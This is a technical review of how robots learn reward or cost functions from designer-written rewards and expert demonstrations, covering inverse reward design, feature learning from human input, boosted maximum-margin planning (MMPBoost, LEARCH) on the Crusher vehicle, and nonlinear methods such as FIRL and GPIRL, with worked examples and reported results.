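
P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃)

A higher β means a more competent designer. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward she could have written. The robot can approximate this with less computation by applying maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched β demonstrations with totals μ̃.

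No route on the first field crosses water, so the water weight doesn't affect any route's probability and the robot learns nothing about it. Suppose the designer wrote −1 for road, −2 for grass and 0 for water, and the robot is sure of the road weight but considers water weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. On a new map, it can cross 10 road cells or 4 water cells. A robot that takes the written reward literally scores the road −10 and the water 0, so it crosses the water. A robot that averages over the possible weights does the same, because the average water weight is also 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst weights it considers possible. Under those, the water scores −40 and the robot takes the road.

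The experiments used random grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Each robot was scored by the share of runs in which it touched lava. In the simplest version, lava had its own feature. Another version reproduced the green grass problem. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but at test time one sensor's reading for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. The cautious robot avoided lava reliably in these simple cases, and far more often than the literal robot.

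The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 raw numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still mostly avoided lava, because rewards that penalized lava fitted the training maps just as well. Every method did much worse when the designer first ran the raw numbers through a classifier that recognized only those three terrains. Such a classifier can label a lava cell as the target, and the robot then cannot detect that the cell is unusual.

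A cautious robot that avoids everything new also avoids good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choices also depend on which situation the designer treats as having zero reward. Moving that zero point doesn't change the best path under one known reward, but it can change which path has the best worst case when the robot considers several possible rewards. Setting the zero at the average features from training worked best in early trials, where the test maps resembled the training maps. No human designers took part in the experiments, so it isn't clear how well the model of Alice's mistakes fits those of real people.

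Later work kept parts of this approach. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the designer's reward is linear in given features, but allows the true reward to come from any family for which the robot can approximate a Bayesian update. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats each of these rewards as an observation of the same true reward.

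### Too many features

Adding every feature that might matter would avoid some of these failures but create others. Suppose one cell of route A is next to a fence, the designer includes a fence feature, and the expert always takes A. Starting from zero, the first step of maximum-entropy learning moves the weights in the direction of the expert's feature totals minus the average over the three routes, which is (3, −2, 0.67) for road, grass and fence. The fence weight is now positive, so on a new map the robot will prefer the fenced one of two otherwise identical roads. More trips on route A won't correct this. Irrelevant features also increase the number of demonstrations needed, as they did on Abbeel and Ng's grid.

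### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot can sometimes detect that none of its candidate rewards fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, when the robot has no feature for distance from the table. A standard Bayesian learner updates its weights toward whichever candidate reward best explains the push, even if none explains it well.

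Their method also estimates how well the robot's rewards explain the person at all. It uses the path formula with an extra factor β:

P(p) ∝ exp(β w·μ(p))

The person chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best path when β is large. Most methods fix β in advance, but this method infers it together with the weights.

On the field, suppose the robot considers the weights (−1, −2) and (−1, −1), and β values of 0, 1 and 5, all equally likely at first. Under either set of weights, the probability that the person takes route B is 33.3% when β is 0, 24.5% when β is 1 and 0.7% when β is 5. After ten trips on B, the robot is 96% sure that β is 0. After ten trips on A instead, it would be 98% sure that β is 5. A low β is a sign that the features may be inadequate.

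The signal is ambiguous, though. A person choosing at random would pick B ten times in a row only once in 59,049 tries, so "random" describes this expert poorly, but it is the best description the robot has. Bobu and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, in which the robot explains the person's input fairly well with the wrong features and attributes the rest to noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer sets of candidate rewards, and the only solution they see is much more, and more varied, human input. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

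### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot has noticed that a feature is missing, it has to learn that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm asks the person for *feature traces* when its estimate of β falls below a threshold. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. The feature's value should be highest at the start of the trace and lowest at the end.

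A small neural network then learns a feature value for every state. Each state on a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of average length (39 states) provides 741 comparisons, and ten such traces provide about 7,400. The robot adds the network's output to φ as one more feature and updates the weights using the correction that its original features could not explain. The reward is still linear in the features, but the designer did not write the new one.

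The researchers compared this method with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations and also took the known features as inputs. In three tasks, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations, even though the demonstrations were longer. The reward learned from demonstrations didn't consistently improve with more data.

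Designers still had to choose the network's inputs. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train on the arm's positions and orientations together, because of accidental correlations, so they gave the network only one or the other.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly different from those taught by the researchers (p = 0.096), though with so few people this is weak evidence that the two sets were equally good. The researchers had told participants which feature to teach, whereas a person who corrects a robot at home has to work out what the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues also accept that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate this way.

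A journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers the case where the person teaches each feature separately before teaching how to combine them.

### Features the teacher neglected

Sometimes the designer includes a feature, but the demonstrations provide little information about its weight. A person concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at a different distance each time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. If the β for laptop distance is 0, that feature's weight disappears from the path formula, so the demonstrations fit any value of the weight equally well.

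In one approach, the robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It uses simulated demonstrations to estimate how much variation is normal for each feature. High variation can mean that the person overlooked the feature or that they don't care about it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

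In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Neglecting a feature didn't always do much damage, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to keep the cup close to the table. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021 (1 is the full range). Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016.

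These effects are small, and most of the gain came from weighting the demonstrations. Once the robot has identified which feature a person was attending to, the weighting lets it ignore what the same demonstration implies about the others. Without this weighting, the named-feature demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences between them weren't significant. The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't test the detector.

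In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two trajectories. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks mainly about the neglected features. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward than standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. In a 12-person study, both this way of selecting questions and naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward, but the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis of which features were neglected.

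If the diagnosis is wrong, the robot throws away a weight that it had already learned well. In simulations with one neglected feature, directing people's attention to only that feature improved the learned reward over the first few questions and then made it worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested it. Both methods also need the relevant feature to be among the candidates, since the robot can't ask about shade, for example, if it isn't on the list.

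## How did boosting extend maximum-margin planning to nonlinear costs?

A linear cost over the features "grass" and "wet" can't single out wet grass unless the designer adds a feature for it. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues' project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, lists feature selection among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning. Between 2006 and 2009, the group used boosting to replace the weighted sum with a function that the learner builds from many simple functions.

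### Gradient descent on a whole function

Linear maximum-margin planning gives cell s the cost c·φ(s), where c is a list of weights. Now let c be any function that turns a feature vector into a cost, so that the cell costs c(φ(s)). The objective is otherwise the same as before:

R[c] = average over maps of { Σ c(φ(s)) over the demonstration − min over p of [ Σ c(φ(s)) over p − L(p) ] }

The thing to adjust is the whole function c. A map contains a finite number of distinct feature vectors, so we can picture c as a table with one cost for each. Suppose the loss-augmented planner returns the path p*. For each feature vector x, count the cells of p* that have those features, and subtract the number of such cells on the demonstrated path:

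U(x) = N_plan(x) − N_demo(x)

Raising the cost of x by a small amount δ adds δ·N_plan(x) to the cost of the planned path and δ·N_demo(x) to the cost of the demonstration, so the objective falls by δ·U(x). The objective therefore falls fastest when each cost changes in proportion to U(x). This raises the cost of terrain that the planner uses too much and lowers the cost of terrain that the expert uses more than the planner does.

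A learner that did exactly this would only change the costs of feature vectors on the two paths. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, call this an extreme form of overfitting, because the new costs would say nothing about any other terrain. Boosting instead picks a simple function h, such as a small decision tree, that comes as close as possible to the wanted changes. It looks for the h that maximizes

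Σ U(x) h(x)

This is a classification problem. Each feature vector x gets the label +1 if the planner visits it more than the expert does and −1 if the expert visits it more, with weight |U(x)|. Any standard classification or regression algorithm can fit h to these labels. The learner adds a small multiple of h to c, runs the planner again, and fits another function to the new labels.

If h must be linear in the features, the best direction is the planned path's feature totals minus the expert's, which is the linear method's update. The nonlinear version therefore compares how often the two paths visit each kind of cell, rather than only their feature totals.

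### A tie that no weighted sum can break

Suppose the expert crosses one cell of dry grass and one of wet road, and the only other path crosses one cell of dry road and one of wet grass. The features record whether a cell is grass and whether it is wet.

| Cell | Features (grass, wet) | Path | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | (1, 0) | expert's | −1 |
| Wet road | (0, 1) | expert's | −1 |
| Dry road | (0, 0) | other | +1 |
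| Wet grass | (1, 1) | other | +1 |

Both paths have feature totals of (1, 1), so the linear learner's slope is zero and its shortfall stays at 2, the loss of the wrong path. But if the expert dislikes wet grass, the two paths are not equally good. With a nonlinear reward, matching feature totals no longer guarantees equal reward, so Ratliff and colleagues defined the problem as imitation under a loss instead of feature matching.

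A decision tree that splits on grass and then on wetness can reproduce all four labels. Adding half of this tree's output to the cost function lowers the cost of the expert's path by 1 and raises the cost of the other path by 1, which gives exactly the required margin. A tree with only one split doesn't help, since each branch contains one cell labelled +1 and one labelled −1.

The new cost function also assigns a higher cost to dry road, because the rejected path happened to cross some. Another map on which the expert drives along dry road would correct this.

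### MMPBoost

In 2006, Ratliff, Bradley, Bagnell and Chestnutt published the first boosted version, MMPBoost, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. It uses each fitted function as a new feature:

1. Run linear maximum-margin planning on the designer's features.
2. On each map, subtract the loss from the costs and run the planner.
3. Label the feature vectors on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
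4. Train a classifier or regressor on these labels.
5. Add its output to φ as one more feature.
6. Run linear maximum-margin planning again on the longer list, refitting all the weights, and return to step 2.

On the wet-grass map, the tree becomes the third feature, and a weight of 0.5 on it breaks the tie. The cost is always linear in its features, but the algorithm constructs some of them.

Refitting the weights also keeps the costs positive, as A* requires. Adding a function to c can make some costs negative, and correcting that is much harder for a general function than for a list of weights, so MMPBoost runs the linear method inside each round. In 2009 its developers said this made MMPBoost harder to implement and usually slower to converge than the algorithm they replaced it with.

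### LEARCH

The replacement is LEARCH, short for "learning to search", which Ratliff and colleagues presented in *Learning to Search*. LEARCH adds each fitted function to the logarithm of the cost. The cost is the exponential of that sum, so it is always positive and needs no correction:

1. Set the logarithm of the cost to 0 everywhere, so that every cell costs 1.
2. On each map, compute the costs, subtract the loss and run the planner.
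3. For each feature vector x, compute U(x), the planned visits minus the expert's visits, over all maps.
4. Label x with the sign of U(x) and give it the weight |U(x)|.
5. Fit a classifier or regressor h to the labels.
6. Add αh to the logarithm of the cost, which multiplies the cost of x by e^(αh(x)), and return to step 2.

(These are the steps as Silver and colleagues list them. The 2009 listing skips the subtraction in step 3 and passes every visit to the regressor separately.)

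When the expert on the field takes route A, and h can be any function of the terrain, a step size of 0.5 gives:

| Costs (road, grass) | A | B minus loss | C minus loss | Planner returns | New costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 | B or C | (0.61, 1.65) |
| (0.61, 1.65) | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 | B | (0.37, 2.72) |
| (0.37, 2.72) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 | B | (0.22, 4.48) |
| (0.22, 4.48) | 1.3 | 4.6 | 13.9 | A | stop |

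Grass now costs 20 times as much as road. With very small steps, the loop would stop with road at 1/3 and grass at 3, a ratio of 9. The linear method with a floor of 2 stopped at a ratio of 2.75, so LEARCH's costs favor the road much more strongly on the second field.

The larger ratios are deliberate. LEARCH extends exponentiated gradient descent, a 1997 method that multiplies weights instead of adding to them and tends to produce a few large values and many small ones. Ratliff and colleagues argue that this suits robots because terrain costs vary over a very wide range. Their argument relies on a prior belief about costs, and the single demonstration on the field provides no evidence for it.

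LEARCH limits the complexity of the cost function through the number of boosting rounds, with no penalty on the function's size. The designer therefore has to choose when to stop, usually by testing the costs on demonstrations held out from training.

### How much of the convexity survives?

Like the earlier objectives, R[c] is convex in the cost function itself. Sums of trees or other simple functions form a convex set, so any local minimum that plain boosting could find there is also a global one. But each step can only move in a direction that the regressor can express, so a poor choice of regressor can stop boosting early.

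Ratliff and colleagues prove that LEARCH's update is a descent direction if h matches the desired changes exactly. In practice h is an approximation, and they do not establish when LEARCH should outperform competing algorithms.

Exponentials of linear functions don't form a convex set, which matters because linear regressors are the cheapest choice for h. A sum of linear functions is itself linear, so the final cost is

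c(x) = exp(v·x)

with one weight in v for each of the designer's features. An extra unit of a feature multiplies the cost of a cell by a fixed factor. This is the *log-linear* version.

Suppose the only feature is slope, which is +1 uphill, −1 downhill and 0 on the flat, and each cell costs e^(v·slope), where v is the learned weight. The expert goes around a bump over three flat cells, although the path over the bump takes only one uphill cell and one downhill cell. At v = 0 every cell costs 1 and the objective is 3. At v = 2 and v = −2 the path over the bump costs 7.5, the expert's path still costs 3, and the objective is 0, so the objective is not convex in v. The learner starts at v = 0 and stays there, because slope sums to 0 along both paths and a linear regressor has nothing to fit. A tree that separates flat cells from sloped cells would solve this at once, as would a designer who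 supplied steepness instead of slope.

LEARCH can also fail because of its inputs. If the expert takes route B, which no function of road and grass can make the lowest-cost route, LEARCH raises the cost of road in one round and lowers it in the next, forever.

### Linear against log-linear costs

Ratliff and colleagues compared linear maximum-margin planning with log-linear LEARCH on satellite images. They deliberately used weak features, namely the greyscale image and blurred copies of it. The best linear cost was nearly the same everywhere, so the planner ignored the terrain and took close to the shortest path. The log-linear cost reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region after six rounds. It also reached a much lower objective value within 20 rounds than the linear version did in 300.

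The log-linear version also did better on held-out paths when both versions used the same stronger features, including colour classes, multispectral data and texture. Each version had one weight per feature, so the gain came from the exponential, not from trees or neural networks.

LEARCH fits h by least squares, which rescales the update according to the features on the two paths. The log-linear version therefore doesn't depend on the designer's choice of units, unlike the linear method.

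### Footsteps and grasps

*Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa, 2007) applied functional gradients to walking and grasping, and the 2009 paper repeats both studies with LEARCH. In these problems the "planner" just computes the cost of every option and picks the one with the lowest cost.

The walking robot was LittleDog, a four-legged machine made by Boston Dynamics. The program chose the next position of one foot from 961 candidates in a square ahead of it. Some inputs described the action, such as how far the robot would have to stretch and how stable its stance would be. Others described the ground beneath the foot, using smoothed heights and curved surfaces fitted to the terrain. Each h was a small neural network with 15 hidden units. The training data came from a person steering the robot over rough ground.

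The learned costs led the robot to place its feet in stable cracks in the rock, as the expert had. On flat ground, where only the action inputs mattered, it still took feasible steps. The exponential helped here as well, since the 2007 version without it generalized only when the loss stayed between 0 and 1, while LEARCH worked with the plain squared distance between the chosen foothold and the expert's.

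The grasping study used a three-fingered Barrett hand. Given a direction of approach, the program chose from 2,496 combinations of hand rotation, finger spread and how far to back off before closing the fingers. The inputs were distances to the object along imaginary rays from the fingertips and palm, which a standard compression method reduced to 15 numbers. A person supplied 23 example grasps in simulation. The researchers trained on 22 and predicted the remaining one, and they report that the predictions usually generalized well.

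Both studies present their results as pictures, without success rates. They show that the loop works with neural networks and very little data, but they don't compare it against a linear cost on the same inputs, so they don't measure how much the nonlinearity added.

### Crusher's maps from the air

The strongest evidence comes from Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle developed under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Before a run, Crusher received a cost map made from satellite or aerial data. Engineers had been making these maps by hand, which took several days per site according to the 2009 paper. With LEARCH, a person instead drew example paths on the image.

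The researchers compared the two kinds of map on a site of about 60 km². A team member who had not worked on the maps drew the test paths. The score was a loss between 0 and 1 that grows as the planned path moves away from the drawn one. The hand-tuned map scored 0.675 and the learned map 0.551, a reduction of 18%. (Silver and colleagues give 23%, which seems to be how much higher the hand-tuned loss was.)

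They also ran Crusher over two courses, once with each map. Crusher's onboard sensors scored the terrain it actually crossed.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
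| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but incurred 23% less cost on one course and 15% less on the other. The hand-tuned map reduced the total cost on the second course but also led the vehicle into the worst terrain of any run. The improvement in average cost is significant at the 5% level if each stretch between waypoints counts as a separate trial, and the improvement in speed only at the 10% level. The onboard costs used to score the runs were themselves hand-tuned, so the comparison was unlikely to favour the learned maps.

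*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported over 150 km of driving with learned maps. By the 2009 paper, the total had grown to more than 600 km in official tests, plus hundreds more in other field tests.

The researchers tried linear functions, neural networks and regression trees as h. Networks and trees fitted the training paths better than linear functions did, but the validation paths worse. The best choice was a mixture based on an idea from MMPBoost. It fitted linear functions until progress stopped, then fitted one small tree, added the tree's output to the features, and went back to linear functions. The resulting cost was mostly linear (in the logarithm) with a few special cases, which the researchers noted is how engineers usually write costs by hand. It is also quick to compute, because the linear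 functions combine into a single list of weights.

### Crusher's own sensors

Learning costs for the onboard sensors was harder because the map changes as the vehicle moves. Silver and colleagues split each recorded drive into moments. At each moment, they compared the path the operator went on to drive with the path the planner would choose from what the sensors had seen so far, counting only the cells in view.

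The recorded path can be a misleading example. If an operator drives straight ahead, sees a dead end and turns back, the path recorded from a point before the dead end was visible includes a turn that made no sense given what the operator could see there. The researchers therefore trained a deliberately complex cost function on each drive and discarded the moments that even this function fitted unusually badly. Removing about 10% of the moments from one drive improved the fit to the rest and slightly improved the result on unseen drives.

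Crusher had two planners. A global one found a route to the goal, and a local one chose among manoeuvres that the vehicle could physically make. The researchers tested a hand-tuned cost function and three learned ones over 295 stretches each, more than 150 km in total:

| Onboard cost function | Commanded speed (m/s) | Safety stops per stretch | Motor current (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.027 | 7.53 |
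| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.054 | 7.11 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.034 | 7.35 |
| Local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.030 | 7.02 |

The function trained with the global planner doubled the rate of safety stops. That planner can turn sharply around an obstacle, so a small cost is enough to make it swerve, but the real vehicle needed a larger one. The function in the last row was trained after replacing each demonstrated path with the closest manoeuvre available to the local planner. Its rate of safety stops was not significantly different from the hand-tuned function's, and Crusher drove faster with less strain on the motors.

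The improvement in driving was slight, but the learned functions took much less work. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 recorded changes to the structure of the hand-tuned function and over 300 to its parameters, which the researchers estimated took hundreds of hours. The learned functions needed about 3 km of demonstrations and a few hours of human time. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) extended the approach to preferences about how to drive as well as where, and again reported better performance than hand tuning with less work from the expert.

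### What the designer still supplies

The engineers still had to design the inputs. Crusher's onboard features included object height and the density of material at wheel level, at hull level and above the vehicle.

A timed test on a 2 km² site measured the benefit of these inputs separately from the benefit of learning. An expert spent 40 minutes training a terrain classifier and 20 minutes choosing a cost for each class, and the resulting map had a loss of 0.56. When LEARCH learned costs from the classifier's five outputs, using paths that took 12 minutes to draw, the loss was 0.52. When it learned from the full set of features without the classifier, the loss was 0.43. Automating the choice of costs therefore helped a little, and using the full features helped about twice as much.

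Changing the inputs also became easier. The researchers had recorded Crusher's raw sensor data during the demonstrations, so when engineers added or altered a feature, they could run the recordings through the new software and relearn the costs without anyone driving the vehicle again.

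## How did regression trees and Gaussian processes build nonlinear rewards from raw features?

Boosting gave Crusher a nonlinear cost function, but Crusher's engineers had already picked inputs that matter to an off-road vehicle. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), the designer supplies a large pool of simple *component features*, many of them irrelevant to the task, and the algorithm has to find the relevant ones and combine them.

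### Fitting a tree to a table of rewards

Their algorithm, FIRL, starts with no features at all and alternates between a table of rewards and a regression tree:

1. Find a reward for each state that makes every action the expert took the best one available, by a set margin. Of all such tables, choose the one closest to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to this table, using the component features as its questions.
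3. Turn each leaf of the tree into a feature, equal to 1 in the states that end up in that leaf and 0 elsewhere. Return to step 1 with these features.

Step 1 is a quadratic program. Its unknowns are the reward and the value of each state, and the condition that one action is better than another is linear in both.

A regression tree sorts states into leaves using yes/no questions, such as whether the nearest car is within two cells, and predicts the average reward in each leaf. Each leaf is reached by a particular series of answers, so it represents a conjunction such as "wet and grass". The final reward is still a weighted sum of features, with one weight per leaf, but the algorithm builds those features from the raw ones.

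Suppose the expert on the field always takes route B, one of B's road cells is in the shade, and the component features are road, grass and shade. In the first round there are no features yet for the rewards to stay close to, so the program returns the smallest reward table that makes B best. With a margin of 3.7 (chosen to give round numbers), the table has 0.5 on each cell of B, −0.2 on each cell of A and −0.3 on each cell of C.

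The tree then splits on the feature that best separates high rewards from low ones. Splitting on shade removes 14% of the squared error, and splitting on road or grass removes less than 1%, so shade comes first. If the tree stops there, the new features are "shaded" and "not shaded". In the next round, a reward of 3.7 for shade and 0 for everything else meets both margins and is a weighted sum of the two features, so the loop converges. FIRL has dropped road and grass without anyone marking them as irrelevant.

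If shade isn't in the pool, FIRL fails like every other method. The tree can also miss a useful conjunction because it picks one question at a time. On the wet-grass map, a single split can't separate the two paths, so a tree that splits only when the error falls would never make its first split.

Levine and colleagues point out that a reward defined on the tree's leaves also transfers to any environment where the component features are defined.

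### A highway full of irrelevant features

On a simulated highway, Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost, the boosted form of maximum-margin planning, and with two linear methods. They used two experts. The "lawful" one avoids driving fast in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids driving fast near police cars. These are the results for the lawful expert:

| Method | Wrong actions | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
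|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.50 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

FIRL and the boosted versions had similar shares of wrong actions, but they differed more in the other two columns. FIRL's feature expectations were less than a third as far from the expert's as those of any other method. The linear methods and plain MMPBoost drove at about speed 1, the same as random driving. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is designed to match feature expectations, but surprisingly it did hardly better than random on that measure. One possible reason is that their guarantee covers a mixture of policies, and a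 single policy from the mixture can be much further from the expert.

Plain MMPBoost did no better than the linear method it extends. It begins with a weighted sum of every feature in the pool, and Levine and colleagues say the irrelevant ones overwhelm it. They also tried starting it with one feature and letting the trees add the others. When they started with the feature for speed 1, which they knew to be relevant, the learned policy matched the expert's average speed but sometimes drove fast in the right lane, which the expert avoids. They suggest a deeper reason for these results is that MMPBoost's classifiers compare only the states on the expert's and the planner's paths, while FIRL's program works with the whole state space.

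FIRL's inventors ran this test on a task with many distractors, which FIRL was built to ignore. MMPBoost might do better on a problem like Crusher's, where most of the inputs matter.

### A prior over reward functions

FIRL treats every recorded action as the best one available, so the expert's mistakes distort the reward it learns. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), the same researchers introduced GPIRL. It replaces FIRL's tree with a Gaussian process and its constraints with the maximum-entropy model, which allows for mistakes.

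A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Choose any few inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* sets how strongly the values at two inputs depend on each other. GPIRL uses

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ [ λ₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + λ_k(x_k − x′_k)² ] )

where x and x′ are the feature vectors of two states. States with similar features get similar rewards. The number β sets how large the rewards tend to be, and each λ sets how much its feature matters. If the λ for a feature is 0, two states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward. If it is large, their rewards are nearly independent.

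GPIRL learns the λ's from the demonstrations. Suppose the expert takes route B on ten days. If the kernel ignores shade, the model gives B a probability of at most 1/3, so the log-probability of the ten trips is at most −11.0. If the kernel instead puts a large λ on shade and almost none on road and grass (with β = 4), the best rewards are about 2.8 for the shaded cell and −0.85 for all the others. The probability of B is then 93%, and the log-probability of the trips is −0.7. Fitting the demonstrations therefore raises the λ on shade.

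The reward for shade doesn't grow without limit, as it would with no prior, because the Gaussian process makes large rewards improbable.

### Inducing points

The learner doesn't need a separate unknown for every state. It picks a small set of *inducing points*, which are feature vectors x₁ to x_n, and learns only the rewards u₁ to u_n at those points. Every other state's reward is the average that the Gaussian process predicts from them:

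r(s) = α₁k(φ(s), x₁) + … + α_n k(φ(s), x_n),  with α = K⁻¹u

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the inducing points. The learner then looks for the rewards u and the kernel settings that maximize

ln P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ ln|K| + ln P(β, λ)

The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood. The second penalizes rewards that don't fit the kernel, and the term with the determinant |K| penalizes complicated kernels. The last term is a prior on the kernel's settings.

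The two middle terms determine whether a fence matters. For example, suppose one road cell is beside the fence and another is away from it, with β = 4. If both have a reward of −2, the two terms add up to −1.0 when the rewards are independent and +0.3 when their correlation is 0.9 (leaving out constants), which favors ignoring the fence. If the rewards are −2 and +2, the sums are −1.0 and −9.2, which favors treating the fence as relevant.

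This preference for simple kernels can lead to a degenerate solution. As the correlation approaches 1, the determinant term grows without limit, and if the rewards also shrink to 0, the fit term adds no penalty, so a reward that is zero everywhere would get an infinite score. Ordinary Gaussian-process regression avoids this because it fits noisy observed outputs, whereas GPIRL never observes a reward. Levine and colleagues fix the problem by adding a little noise to the positions of the inducing points, so no two can coincide, and by using a prior that penalizes points whose rewards nearly determine each other. A further penalty pushes the λ's of irrelevant features toward zero.

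### What GPIRL gives up

Because GPIRL tunes its kernel, its objective is no longer convex in general and can have several peaks.

The learner is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution with Levine and colleagues' second kernel, which is meant for rewards that jump at a threshold. This kernel first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve whose centre m and width ℓ the learner estimates. Unlike a linear learner, GPIRL can then move a threshold that the designer got wrong. However, as the curve gets steeper, small changes to m stop affecting the score, so a learner that sharpens the curve too early stays at the wrong threshold. Levine and colleagues needed a few random restarts to find a good solution consistently.

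The computation is also heavier. At each step the learner inverts K, and the work grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. This takes about a billion operations with one point for each cell of a 32 by 32 grid, but about 2 million with 128 points. The learner also recomputes the soft values of all the states at each step, as maximum-entropy learning does. Levine and colleagues placed inducing points at the states the expert visited and added random ones to reach the chosen number. Two well-placed points are enough if the true reward has two constant regions, but the right locations aren't known in advance.

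GPIRL also discards the uncertainty that a Gaussian process provides. If a pond's feature vector is far from every inducing point, the predicted reward is close to 0, which may be the highest reward on the map. The Gaussian process would also give a large variance there, which a robot could use to avoid the pond or ask for a demonstration. Levine and colleagues suggested both uses but did not implement them.

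### Objectworld

To test GPIRL, Levine and colleagues built *objectworld*, a 32 by 32 grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in other cells within 3 of outer colour 1, and zero everywhere else. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its actions go wrong.

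The learner received either continuous or discrete features. Each continuous feature is the distance to the nearest object with a given inner or outer colour, and each discrete feature records whether one of those distances is below a given threshold. With two colours there are 128 discrete features, and the true reward uses two of them. A linear reward over the discrete features can represent any function of each distance separately, but not a conjunction of conditions on two distances. A linear reward over the continuous features is more limited, because it can only rise or fall at a constant rate with each distance. Adding a conjunction for every pair of discrete features would require 8,128 conjunctions for two colours and 294,528 for twelve, not counting negations.

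They measured the *expected value difference*, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, both computed with the true reward. In the field example, if the true weights are −1 for road and −2 for grass and the learner returns −1 for both, the robot takes C instead of A and the difference is 2. Each test used eight random grids. They scored the learned reward on the training grid and on four new ones with the objects in other places.

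With 16 or more demonstrations, each a path of 8 steps, GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as the true reward's, including on the new grids. Sixteen paths cover at most about an eighth of the cells. Linear maximum entropy and FIRL improved with more data but still did worse than GPIRL. A penalty that pushes irrelevant weights to zero helped the linear method, though it still couldn't express the reward. FIRL built an overly complex reward that made every mistake by the expert look optimal. The researchers did not test FIRL on continuous features because it needs discrete ones.

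### Police on the highway

The highway test had three lanes, and the other vehicles were cars or motorcycles, either civilian or police. The expert drove as fast as possible but kept to at most double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The expert's reward is nonlinear because the penalty for speed depends on whether police are near.

GPIRL beat the earlier methods only modestly on the training highway with discrete features, but by a large margin when the learned rewards were applied to new highways. Levine and colleagues take this to mean that the other methods had learned rewards that relied on coincidental patterns in the training road. For example, if a police car is always in the left lane during training, a penalty on the left lane reproduces the expert's driving there but fails once the police move.

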